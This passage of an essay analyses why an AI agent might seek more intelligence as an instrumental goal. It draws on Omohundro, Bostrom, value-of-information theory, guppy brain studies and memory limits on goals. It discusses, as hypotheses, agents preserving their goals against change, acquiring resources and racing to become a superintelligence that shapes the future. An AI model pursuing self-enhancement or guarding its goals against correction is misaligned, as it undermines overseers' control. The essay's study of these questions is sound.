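# Intelligence expansion as an instrumental goal: why an agent might seek more brainpower and a wider range of goals

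## The claim that almost any agent would want more intelligence

Intelligence expansion, or self-enhancement, is when an agent improves its own thinking or builds a more capable successor to carry on its work. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that almost any sufficiently capable agent would have reason to do this, whatever it ultimately wants, because better thinking helps with nearly everything. The claim took its present form in 2007 and 2008, and arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous rely heavily on it. If it is right, a machine with a modest job could have a motive to become far more intelligent, even though nobody gave it that motive. A related idea, that a more intelligent agent may have more goals open to it as well as better ways of reaching the goal it has, has received much less study. Whether the agent would want those extra goals is a separate question.

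### Agents, goals and limits

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a working definition of an agent as, roughly, something that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. This definition covers people and animals as well as machines. The standard example in this literature, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003, is an agent that wants paperclips. It "wants" them only in the sense that it ranks possible futures by how many paperclips they contain and picks the action it expects to produce the most paperclips.

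Paperclips are this agent's final goal, meaning it wants them for their own sake. Steel wire, electricity and a factory are instrumental goals. The agent wants them because they help it make paperclips, and it would lose interest in them if they stopped helping.

An ideal paperclip agent would compare every course of action open to it and take the best. Real agents are bounded, which means they have limited time, memory, knowledge and computing power and therefore cannot always find the best action. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power a creature actually has, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces a large field of research to this proposal. An agent's cognitive capacity is the speed, memory, knowledge and concepts with which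 it models the world and chooses. The claim that almost any agent would want more intelligence depends on agents being bounded. A bounded paperclip agent misses some paperclips because it did not think of a better plan, or thought of it too late, whereas an agent without limits would have nothing to gain from self-enhancement.

### Two theses about intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine could, for example, have the final goal of making paperclips. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which doesn't determine which ends to pursue. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains as most people do, except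 that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a second argument for the thesis. Suppose rich aliens offered a million dollars for each paperclip. People would have little trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat, do research and keep the machines running. The reasoning would be the same for an agent that wanted the paperclips for their own sake. This supports a strong form of the thesis, on which an agent with a given goal faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones engineers will build. Bostrom also allows some exceptions, such as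 a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal.

Even if final goals can vary this freely, Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, allows some predictions about an agent whose final goal is unknown. Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because a few things are useful for almost any goal. These include continued existence, resources and, he argues, a better mind.

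Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* offers a semi-formal version of "useful for almost everything". An agent has a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it, and picks the plan with the highest expected score. A kind of plan is convergent if, for most utility functions, the plan with the highest expected score is of that kind. Arbital suggests an admittedly arbitrary standard for "most": 90 per cent of the utility functions that can be written as short, tractable computer programs. Nobody has made this count, so in practice a claim of convergence rests on judgement.

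The definition is also stricter than it looks, because self-enhancement must belong to the best available plan, not just yield more paperclips than idleness. Similarly, a $20,000 air ticket to San Francisco is better than staying at home for someone who wants to get there, but it is a poor choice if another seller charges $400.

An agent also will not necessarily do what would help it. Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do in a single sentence, but Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no such scruples, which makes it a convenient example but possibly an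 unrepresentative one.

### Omohundro's argument for a drive to self-improvement

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves. The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008 and is usually cited with that date. He explained his reasoning most plainly in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*. His example was a chess-playing robot, but the argument applies equally to an AI that makes paperclips.

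The argument starts from an agent that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. Once the agent is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software or hardware. For an agent that makes paperclips, buying a spool of wire yields one batch, whereas a better planning algorithm improves every decision it makes from then on. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, weighs the one-time effort of discovering and implementing an improvement against benefits that last for the rest of the agent's existence. An agent that improves itself earlier therefore has longer to benefit.

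Suppose an agent makes 1,000 paperclips a day and could double its output by stopping for ten days to redesign itself. Over a hundred days, the redesign would raise its total from 100,000 paperclips to 180,000. Over fifteen days, it would lower the total from 15,000 to 10,000. Whether self-improvement serves the agent's goal therefore depends on how long the agent has to benefit and how large the gain is relative to the work it gives up.

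The same permanence makes self-modification risky. If a change to the code also shifted the agent's goal, say from making paperclips to making staples, the agent would spend the rest of its life making the wrong thing, judged by its current goals. Omohundro infers that the agent will study itself closely before changing anything. It will also want to state its goals explicitly, because its later versions will modify themselves too and will need a clear record of what those changes are for. Self-enhancement is thus linked to goal preservation, which means keeping one's present final goals so that one's future self still works toward them.

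An agent that examines itself also finds faults in its preferences. Omohundro imagines someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. That person could keep driving in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. Fixing such a fault is an improvement by the agent's own standards, provided the repair does not take too many resources, so Omohundro expects self-improving systems to behave more and more like the consistent decision-makers of economic theory. He doubts that designers could forbid the process, because a system that could not change its own code might build another system to do the improved thinking for it.

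The strength of this argument depends on its assumptions. If an agent can alter itself, knows that it can, and has a long future in which to benefit, the conclusion follows easily. Omohundro makes the much stronger claim that nearly every powerful system will be in this position. His later one-line version, in Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states the condition explicitly: if your goal is to play good chess, and better algorithms would make you play better, then you should try to improve your algorithms. He adds that the logic fails for some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thinks that these hardly matter for real systems. The condition most open to dispute is that better algorithms would help the agent achieve its goal.

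### What a "drive" is, and Bostrom's version

Omohundro calls the urge to self-improve a drive, and defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". On this definition, a designer might prevent the urge, but would have to take steps to do so.

Bostrom accepts the underlying idea and avoids the word. In people, a drive is something felt, a pull that willpower sometimes manages to resist, and he sees no reason to expect anything of the kind in a machine that merely works out what would be useful. Most adults file tax returns, since failing to do so would get in the way of much else that they want, yet nobody speaks of a drive to file taxes. Arbital makes the same point with air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, and it would be a mistake to conclude that passengers have a built-in love of buying tickets. The paperclip agent likewise needs no appetite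 for intelligence. It only has to notice that a cleverer version of itself would make more paperclips. (Human curiosity is different. Evolution did give people a separate appetite for finding things out, whether or not the knowledge is of any use to them.)

Bostrom argues that gains in rationality and intelligence, which he calls cognitive enhancement, tend to improve an agent's decisions and so make it more likely to achieve its final goals. We should therefore expect many kinds of intelligent agent to want such gains as a means, and to want many kinds of information for the same reason. Unlike Omohundro's argument, this one does not depend on a system rewriting its code. Bostrom adds that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what would be useful to it. This matters for prediction because an agent cannot act on a reason it has not grasped. For example, a program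 will not set out to get more computing power if it does not know that it is a program, or that it does better with more computing power.

Bostrom's conclusion is also more guarded, since he writes of "many types" of agent while Omohundro writes of almost all. He lists cases in which extra intelligence is not worth acquiring. He expects an agent to value it very highly in one special situation, when the agent has more or less unlimited ambitions and a chance to become the first superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one. Such an agent might gain enough of a lead to shape the whole future to its liking.

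Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, among the claim's best-known defenders, still make essentially Bostrom's argument, with fewer reservations. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that whatever you want, you can probably achieve it better if you make yourself smarter (*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*). On another page, *Instrumental Convergence*, they predict that a superintelligence would want to improve itself to find better solutions to all its other problems. They think an AI might also come to want greater intelligence for its own sake, but their prediction does not depend on this.

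### Serving one goal and having more goals

All of these arguments hold the agent's goal fixed. The chess robot still pursues chess and the paperclip agent still pursues paperclips, and extra capacity changes only how well they do it. A separate claim is that extra capacity widens the range of goals an agent can have. A participant in *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that people can have goals a cow cannot conceive of, so a superintelligence would probably have goals that people cannot fathom.

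The phrase "can have" is ambiguous, and this seriously weakens a claim that otherwise sounds right. The goals an agent "can have" may mean the goals it could achieve, the goals it could represent, or the final goals it might come to adopt.

An agent's achievable goals are those it could bring about if it tried. On at least one influential account, a more intelligent agent has more of them almost by definition. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed dozens of definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), this is among the closest things the field has to a consensus. Tarsney likewise counts cognitive enhancement as a way of increasing an agent's power to get what it wants. The agent need not care about the goals it could achieve. Suppose someone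 offered the paperclip agent a million paperclips for a malaria vaccine. If it could then produce one, the vaccine is among its achievable goals, even though it was never a final goal.

An agent's representable goals are those it can express in its own concepts and use to guide its choices. They depend on its ontology, the objects and categories in which it describes the world. If its ontology includes wire, heat and position but nothing like a promise, the agent cannot aim to keep a promise, however fast it computes. Some goals can be expressed but cannot guide choices. Arbital gives the example of a goal that concerns a certain numerical code computed from the exact quantum state of the whole universe. A person can write that goal down but cannot tell which action would further it. An agent can, however, be guided by a goal it has no hope of achieving. A medieval physician could spend a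 lifetime working to rid Europe of the plague without having the means to do so.

Being able to consider more goals is different from adopting them as final goals, and the 2014 discussion shows how easily the two are confused. The same participant imagined a man with a few simple wants who suddenly becomes a genius, and argued that the goals of a self-improving mind would change, "if only because the set of goals to consider will considerably expand". A larger set of goals to consider changes what the mind can represent, but it takes a further premise to show that the mind would adopt any of them. The paperclip agent might understand friendship well enough to predict how friends behave and still want only paperclips. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such an agent is at least possible.

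A reason to widen one range of goals need not be a reason to widen another. The paperclip agent has an obvious interest in new abilities, at least those that bear on paperclips. It also has an interest in new concepts when they help it to plan, so it would probably benefit from learning "alloy" and "market price" but not the vocabulary of wine tasting. In an early paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) expected self-improving systems to develop new concepts as part of what he called a creativity drive, which would also widen the range of goals they could represent as a by-product. But the paperclip agent has reason to avoid new final goals, since a future self that cared about something else would make fewer paperclips. This can differ for an agent with a less simple goal, such as one Bostrom mentions whose final goal is to become an agent moved by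 compassion, and which would therefore have reason to change what it cares about.

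## What extra thinking is worth to an agent with a fixed goal

An agent that wants only paperclips has to judge extra intelligence by its net effect on the number of paperclips. Decision theorists, computer scientists and economists have each analyzed part of this problem, mostly without superintelligence in mind. Their results support the claim that better thinking is useful to a great many agents, but they also include cases where the gain is zero and cases where a sensible agent stops well short of the most intelligence it could get.

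### Information that costs nothing

The simplest case is free information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of this idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

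In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the result with a bet on a racehorse, Red Rum, that wins or loses a dollar. If the horse has an even chance of winning, betting is worth nothing on average, the same as not betting. Now suppose a tipster offers a free forecast. He is as likely to predict a win as a loss, and the horse's chance of winning is 80 per cent if he predicts a win and 20 per cent if he predicts a loss. Someone who listens can choose to bet only when he predicts a win. That bet is worth 60 cents on average, and he predicts a win half the time, so listening is worth 30 cents. If the tipster knew nothing about horses, the listener could ignore him and be no worse off.

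The general proof has the same shape. Let *a* stand for an act and *p* for a possible result of the observation. Then

$$\sum_{p}\Pr(p)\,\max_{a}EU(a\mid p)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{p}\Pr(p)\,EU(a\mid p)$$

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now, when the agent must pick one act to cover every possible result. The left-hand side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act for each result. The left side can't be smaller, because an informed agent can still pick the same act whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set a separate tax regime for each American state. By its own measure, the government does at least as well in every state, and so in the whole country, as it would with a single regime.

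The proof needs several assumptions. The observation must use no resources, including time, and must not affect the events that determine whether the agent's acts succeed. The agent must maximise expected utility, revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability theory, and know in advance that it will do both. The possible results must also be distinct, so that the agent always knows which one it got.

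Ahmed and Salow challenge the last assumption with an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring directions, with the true one in the middle. The agent can bet on an odd or an even position, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Each has an even chance of winning, so an agent who doesn't look should decline both. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so it is better not to look. The case depends on a disputed account of inexact perception. If the glance left the agent 80 per cent confident of the middle position, it would pick the winning bet and looking would be worthwhile. *Can free evidence be bad?* considers agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact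 probabilities, and finds that Good's theorem does not carry over to them under the plausible decision theories available.

These exceptions are narrow, and for most purposes the theorem is good support for Bostrom's view that agents will value many kinds of information as a means to their goals. But it guarantees only that free information does no harm. As Bostrom notes, information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value to it. For example, an agent that only wants to make paperclips gains nothing from a free list of the racehorse Red Rum's past races, unless it can use the list to win bets and buy wire with the winnings.

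### Paying to think

Good's agent gains by observing the world but never by thinking, because the theory assumes it has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. A bounded agent may have the complete manual for its wire-bending machine and still need time and electricity to work out the fastest setting.

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined what such work is worth. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, state the definition as follows: the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs that computation and then goes on thinking as well as it can, minus the cost of all the thinking involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, write the total that the agent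 is trying to make as large as possible as

$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i - cN\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of computations the agent performs, *c* is the cost of each, and *μᵢ* is the agent's final estimate of how good option *i* is. A faster processor or a better algorithm lowers *c*. Such an improvement is therefore worth the total rise in *V* across all the decisions the agent will use it for, minus what the agent gives up to get it.

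The formula limits how much thinking is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In one of their models, an agent chooses between an option with a known chance of success and one with an unknown chance, which it can simulate. If each simulation costs a hundredth of what success is worth, the best policy never runs more than 22. If the cost falls to a thousandth, the limit rises to 247.

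What the agent thinks about matters as well. Callaway and colleagues point out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second to beat Garry Kasparov, who played at almost the same level while examining about three a second. Choosing the right computations is a hard problem, and working out the perfect choice usually takes more computation than it saves. A common shortcut is to ask whether one more computation would justify the time it takes if it were the last. Hay and colleagues show that an agent using this rule tends to stop thinking too early, since it often takes more than one computation to change its mind.

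Callaway and colleagues give the example of an official deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One simulation may not reassure the official enough to call off the evacuation, but two or more could. They also tested programs on a simple prediction task, in which a program could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for doing so, before guessing one of two outcomes. A program that had learned to take account of later computations scored 20.3 per cent higher on average than one using the one-step rule.

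### A safe with sixteen combinations

A small example shows how badly the one-step rule can fail. A safe has 16 equally likely combinations, and the agent gets one try at opening it to win a prize of 100. Each bit of information, the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question, halves the number of combinations left. The agent can buy bits from a locksmith or work them out from the lock's blueprint, and each bit costs 20 either way.

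| Bits known | Combinations left | Expected prize | Gain from the latest bit | Net, at 20 a bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6.25 | – | 6.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 | 6.25 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 12.5 | −15 |
| 3 | 2 | 50 | 25 | −10 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to buy four bits, for a net 20. But an agent that stops after one, two or three bits does worse than one that buys none and guesses. An agent that looks only one step ahead buys none, because the first bit costs 20 and gains it 6.25. If somebody gave it the first two bits, the same agent would buy the other two.

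In this example, each extra bit is worth more than the last until the agent knows the combination, after which more bits are worth nothing. Knowing the combination is worth 93.75 more than guessing blindly, so the agent should buy all four bits if each costs less than about 23.4. At any higher price, it should buy none.

In some settings, self-enhancement might have little value until it is finished. A planning module that doesn't work yet, like half a proof, is often worth little. An agent in this position has good reason to enhance itself, but it can recognise that reason only if it can foresee the value of the finished enhancement, which is hard for a bounded agent.

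### Why returns usually diminish

The safe example is awkward because the agent faces a single decision and each question yields a whole bit. If the agent instead had a thousand such safes and a thousand bits to divide among them as it likes, using one bit on each safe would open about 125 of them. Using four bits on each of 250 safes and guessing blindly at the rest would open about 297, more than twice as many, with the same average of one bit per safe.

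Economists use a general version of this idea. In 2003 Christopher Sims proposed a model, now known as rational inattention, of a decision-maker who can take in only so much information. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) sets out the problem, which in shortened notation is

$$\max_{P}\sum_{\omega,a}\mu(\omega)\,P(a\mid\omega)\,u(a,\omega)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(a;\omega)\le C$$

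The world is in state *ω* with probability *μ(ω)*. The agent chooses *P(a|ω)*, the probability of performing act *a* in state *ω*, to maximize its expected payoff. The mutual information *I* between state and act measures how closely the agent's choices track the world, and this average quantity may not exceed the capacity *C*. Within that limit, the agent decides what to be well informed about and where to tolerate mistakes.

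For the 16-combination safe, the best possible strategy with an average of one bit wins 48.8 on average, instead of 12.5. With two bits it wins about 71, with three about 88 and with four the full 100. The first bit now adds the most, and each later bit adds less. At a price of 20 a bit, an agent buying whole bits should take two, for a net 31, and the one-step rule leads to the same choice.

*An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) explains why, in general, the value of information measured in this way rises more and more slowly as the amount of information grows. Suppose an agent mixes two strategies half and half, one that uses little information and one that uses a lot. It earns the average of their payoffs and uses at most the average of their information. The best strategy for that average amount must be at least as good as the mixture, so a curve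 of value against information can't fall below a straight line between its ends.

In the safe, a fixed number of bits allows a fixed number of distinct messages. The Russian information theorist Ruslan Stratonovich showed that an agent under this stricter limit never does better than one whose information is limited only on average. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) gives this result and his theorem that the difference between the two becomes negligible for large enough problems. So an agent with thousands of small, similar decisions to make should expect close to smooth, diminishing returns, and running a paperclip factory is more like this than like opening one safe.

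Diminishing returns make the argument for wanting *some* extra thinking much stronger than the argument for wanting as much as possible. The first improvements are the most valuable. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) proves that, when an agent can get each amount of information in its most useful form, even a tiny amount has positive value. (In a less useful form, a small amount is often worth nothing. For example, a tip that raises a horse's chances from 40 to 45 per cent is worthless if the bet is still a bad one.) Almost any such agent therefore has some reason to want more information if getting it takes few enough resources. But if each addition takes the same resources and adds less value, the agent should eventually stop.

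### When an agent should decline

Most of the exceptions that Bostrom lists amount to a small gain or a large cost in the sums above.

Bostrom notes that an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep recounting them and checking its counting. Each test makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. If it maximises expected utility and has nothing better to do, it will keep testing as long as doing so has no downside. Any real downside would soon stop it, because raising its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is worth less than a thousandth of the value of the whole goal. Achieving the goal therefore removes most of the agent's reason to enhance its intelligence, though a small reason could last indefinitely if using more computing power has no downside.

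The agent may also run out of time to think. If it can work out only three bits before somebody removes the safe, it should guess without working out any.

A trusted adviser can also take the place of the agent's own intelligence. If a locksmith who is right nine times in ten sells the combination for 50, the agent nets 40 by buying it, twice what it gets by reasoning the answer out at 20 a bit. Bostrom suggests that an agent with reliable expert advice might be indifferent to having more intelligence of its own. But the agent has to be able to tell good advice from bad, and an adviser with other goals might lie.

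According to a commentary on Bostrom published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, agents can also hand some of their thinking to other agents, which is one reason people are building AI. A paperclip agent could rent a scheduling program without making itself cleverer. This leaves a gap in the argument for self-enhancement, because an agent can have good reason to want better thinking done without having any reason to do it itself. The gap narrows as such tools become more capable. A program that can run the whole factory in pursuit of the agent's goal is hard to distinguish from a more capable successor, and building a successor counts as self-enhancement. An agent worried that changes to its mind might alter its goals would have another reason to prefer tools.

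Ignorance is sometimes useful. Somebody reading a detective novel doesn't want to know who did it, and Bostrom allows that an agent's final goals could include not knowing certain facts. Knowledge can also hurt an agent when others can see that the agent has it. A robber gains nothing by threatening a bank clerk who plainly doesn't know the combination to the safe. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the clerk's knowledge changes how other people behave.

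Becoming fully rational can take more effort than it is worth. An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Bostrom accepts the mathematics but is less concerned about inconsistency than Omohundro. He thinks the result gives an agent no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that never meets a bookmaker who could exploit it, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by staying inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting its beliefs.

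These exceptions don't make enhancement a bad investment in general. They matter most for agents with small tasks or little time left to act. They don't fit well when an agent has an open-ended goal, many decisions ahead of it and ways to improve that use few resources.

### What brains cost animals

Bostrom's example of an agent that gives up intelligence is the sea squirt. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and, having less need to process information, digests part of its own brain. (He adds that academics sometimes notice something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

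According to *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks*, the sea squirt does lose its photoreceptors and most of its larval neurons when it settles. But other cells in the larval nervous system then produce most of the neurons of the adult nervous system, which includes a new cerebral ganglion, the structure Bostrom describes the animal as digesting. The adult can still respond to light by contracting its siphons or releasing eggs and sperm. Because the sea squirt replaces a brain suited to swimming with one suited to sitting still, it is a better example of fitting a mind to its circumstances than of doing without one.

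Better evidence on the drawbacks of larger brains comes from an experiment with guppies. A team of biologists led by Alexander Kotrschal bred the fish for large or small brains relative to body size. According to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, they started with three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs. A guppy's brain can be weighed only after its death, so they let each pair breed at least twice, then dissected the parents and bred from the offspring of those with the relatively largest and smallest brains. This produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines, whose brains differed by 9 per cent after two generations and by up to 14 per cent after three.

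In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) tested whether fish benefited from larger brains. They put cards with two or four symbols at the sides of a tank and gave food only beside one of the numbers. Later they showed the cards without food and recorded which side each fish swam to first. Large-brained females had learned which number meant food better than small-brained ones. But their larger brains left the fish with smaller guts and fewer offspring.

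Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that the test measured learning. They suggested that the large-brained fish might have preferred one number of symbols from the start, or been hungrier. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference, and that large-brained females were no keener to eat. But their feeding comparison involved only 24 fish, so it could have missed a modest difference. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports a later test of 96 females from these lines, which found no effect of brain size on how the fish learned when the rewarded choice kept switching. A larger brain seems to help guppies with some tasks, but the evidence for a general gain in intelligence is weaker.

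Large brains still had disadvantages in later generations. *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) reports on 60 fish kept in separate tanks with plenty of food and no predators. The small-brained fish lived 1,274 days on average, 22 per cent longer than the large-brained fish, which lived 1,044. The paper suggests that a large brain takes energy away from maintaining the rest of the body, although this was not measured directly. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that, where there were predators, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males did not.

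A larger brain thus helped some fish in a dangerous place but was a burden in a safe one. This is what one would expect if the value of intelligence is the improvement in decisions minus the value of the resources it uses. However, the guppies did not choose their larger brains, and breeding for brain size may have changed other traits too. The particular trade-offs, such as smaller guts, need not carry over to machines, though computers also need power and hardware.

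### How far self-modification can go

An agent that wants more intelligence may not be able to gain much. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an agent can improve its predictions only so far by changing its own program. Since prediction is a large part of intelligence, he concludes that a runaway "intelligence explosion" is unlikely.

He begins with a simple growth model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

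$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. A more intelligent system can put in more effort. If resistance stays the same, a system that gains 10 points a month at level 100 might gain 20 a month at level 200, and growth is exponential. But improvements may get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. If resistance also doubles between those levels, the system still gains only 10 points a month, and growth is linear.

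To find out how resistance behaves, Benthall considers an agent that predicts by Bayes' rule, which combines prior beliefs with data to give a probability for each hypothesis. Such an agent could improve in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them because, by definition, it holds them before seeing any data. Finally, it could get better data. Benthall sees no fixed limit on this, but the data must come from the world, not from the agent's own code.

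An agent that wants to open a safe with sixteen equally likely combinations needs four bits of information. Thinking can give it all four if it has the lock's blueprint. But if it has no information about the lock, its chance of guessing the combination stays at one in sixteen however long it thinks.

But we can't judge how much such limits matter without knowing how far away they are. An agent that calculates poorly and slowly can improve a great deal before it reaches them, and Benthall doesn't estimate how much. His treatment of prior beliefs also fits an ideal agent better than a bounded one. Bayes' rule divides probability among hypotheses the agent already has. A real reasoner may not have thought of the right hypothesis, and can improve its predictions by coming up with it, even without new data. In some fields, an agent can also generate its own evidence. The Go programs that Hay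 and colleagues study choose moves by simulating games, which they can do because they already know the rules.

Benthall says that his argument is not decisive. It concerns how fast an agent could improve, and he accepts that whether the agent wants to improve is a separate matter. If he is right, an agent that wanted better predictions would put its effort into getting hardware and data. Self-enhancement would then be slower and depend more on the outside world, and the agent would have a stronger reason to seek resources beyond its own code.

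## How cognitive limits restrict the goals an agent can have

Making paperclips is an easy goal to have. It takes a few words to state, and an agent that can recognise and count paperclips can tell how well it is doing. Other goals demand far more memory, knowledge or computing power, and an agent without enough of these may be unable to pursue those goals or even represent them.

Bostrom mentions two cognitive limits on goals when he states the orthogonality thesis. First, a very unintelligent system might lack the memory to have very complex motivations. Second, an agent may not really "have" a goal unless the goal shapes its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. If an engineer copied the Universal Declaration of Human Rights onto a thermostat's memory chip, the thermostat would go on switching the heating on and off as before, because it could not apply the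 text to its decisions.

A shortage of memory can narrow the goals an agent already has. Bostrom notes that if part of a utility function takes a lot of memory or processing, and is unlikely ever to make a difference, the agent has a reason to delete it. A cleaning robot with detailed preferences about the layout of cities on Mars might do better by its own standards if it deleted them and used the space for a map of the kitchen.

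### Counting rankings

A counting argument shows how much memory a goal can require. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and a goal is a strict ranking of them from best to worst. Any of the ten can come first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on, which makes 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 rankings. An agent that could hold any one of these must have a different internal state for each. Twenty-one bits of memory have 2,097,152 states, which is too few, and 22 bits have 4,194,304, which is enough. In general, an arbitrary ranking of *n* outcomes takes

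$$\lceil \log_2 (n!) \rceil \text{ bits}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Twenty outcomes take 62 bits, a hundred take 525 and a million take about 18.5 million, or 2.3 megabytes. Falling short by a little rules out a lot. An agent with 22 bits can hold every ranking of ten outcomes, but fewer than two in a trillion of the rankings of twenty.

Outcomes also multiply quickly. A panel of ten light switches has 1,024 possible patterns, and an arbitrary ranking of them takes about 8,770 bits to store. A ranking for 20 switches takes about 19 million bits, and one for 200 takes about 3 × 10⁶², which is more than a trillion bits for every atom in the Earth. A cleverer encoding would not help, because the number of short codes is limited and each can represent only one ranking.

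The argument applies to arbitrary goals, but most goals that people have described are far from arbitrary. "Have as many lights on as possible" ranks all the patterns of 200 switches, with some ties, and fits in one line. A typical ranking of those patterns follows no rule, so the only way to store it is to write it out in full. A small memory therefore rules out nearly all goals in a large domain, but it may still hold many of the orderly ones.

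The length of a goal's description depends on the agent's concepts. "Keep your promises" takes three words in English, but an agent without the concept of a promise would have to describe it using particles and positions, and might run out of memory before it finished. New concepts can therefore let an agent represent a goal it couldn't before, without any increase in memory, though a change of ontology can also unsettle the goals it already has.

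### Are the limits weak?

Bostrom calls the constraints on his thesis "weak", but the writer Lincoln Cannon disagrees. In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, Cannon (2012) argues that if a simple agent cannot have a complex purpose, then innumerable purposes are beyond any given agent's capacity, which hardly sounds like a weak constraint. He bases this objection on memory, and says he is not sure he understands what Bostrom means about connecting goals to decisions.

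The counting argument supports Cannon's claim. A finite memory has finitely many states, while there are infinitely many possible goals. But this is true of every finite mind, so infinitely many goals are beyond a superintelligence as well as a mouse. Counting the excluded goals therefore can't show how much more restricted the mouse is. The more important questions are which goals each of them lacks and whether anyone would have a use for those goals.

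Cannon asks which goals a given agent could have, while Bostrom's thesis is mostly used to ask how intelligent an agent with a given goal could be. For the second question, memory sets a minimum level of intelligence but no maximum, since a goal simple enough for a mouse is simple enough for a superintelligence. In a comment on Arbital's entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano likewise reads Bostrom's phrase "more or less any level of intelligence" as making an exception only for low levels.

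In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong builds this restriction into his thesis. An agent could not function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal took twenty years each time. He therefore argues only that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal "of feasible complexity" that doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. This claim is enough to support his main warning that a highly intelligent machine need not have good goals. Cannon's point still holds for any particular agent, because which goals are feasible depends on how much memory and time the agent has.

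### Goals that are easy to state and hard to pursue

Some goals take little memory but an impossible amount of computation, and Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis makes an exception for them. According to Arbital, "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals", where a problem is tractable if a realistic amount of computing can solve it. Making paperclips is tractable, but the goal about a numerical code computed from the quantum state of the universe is not, and neither is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

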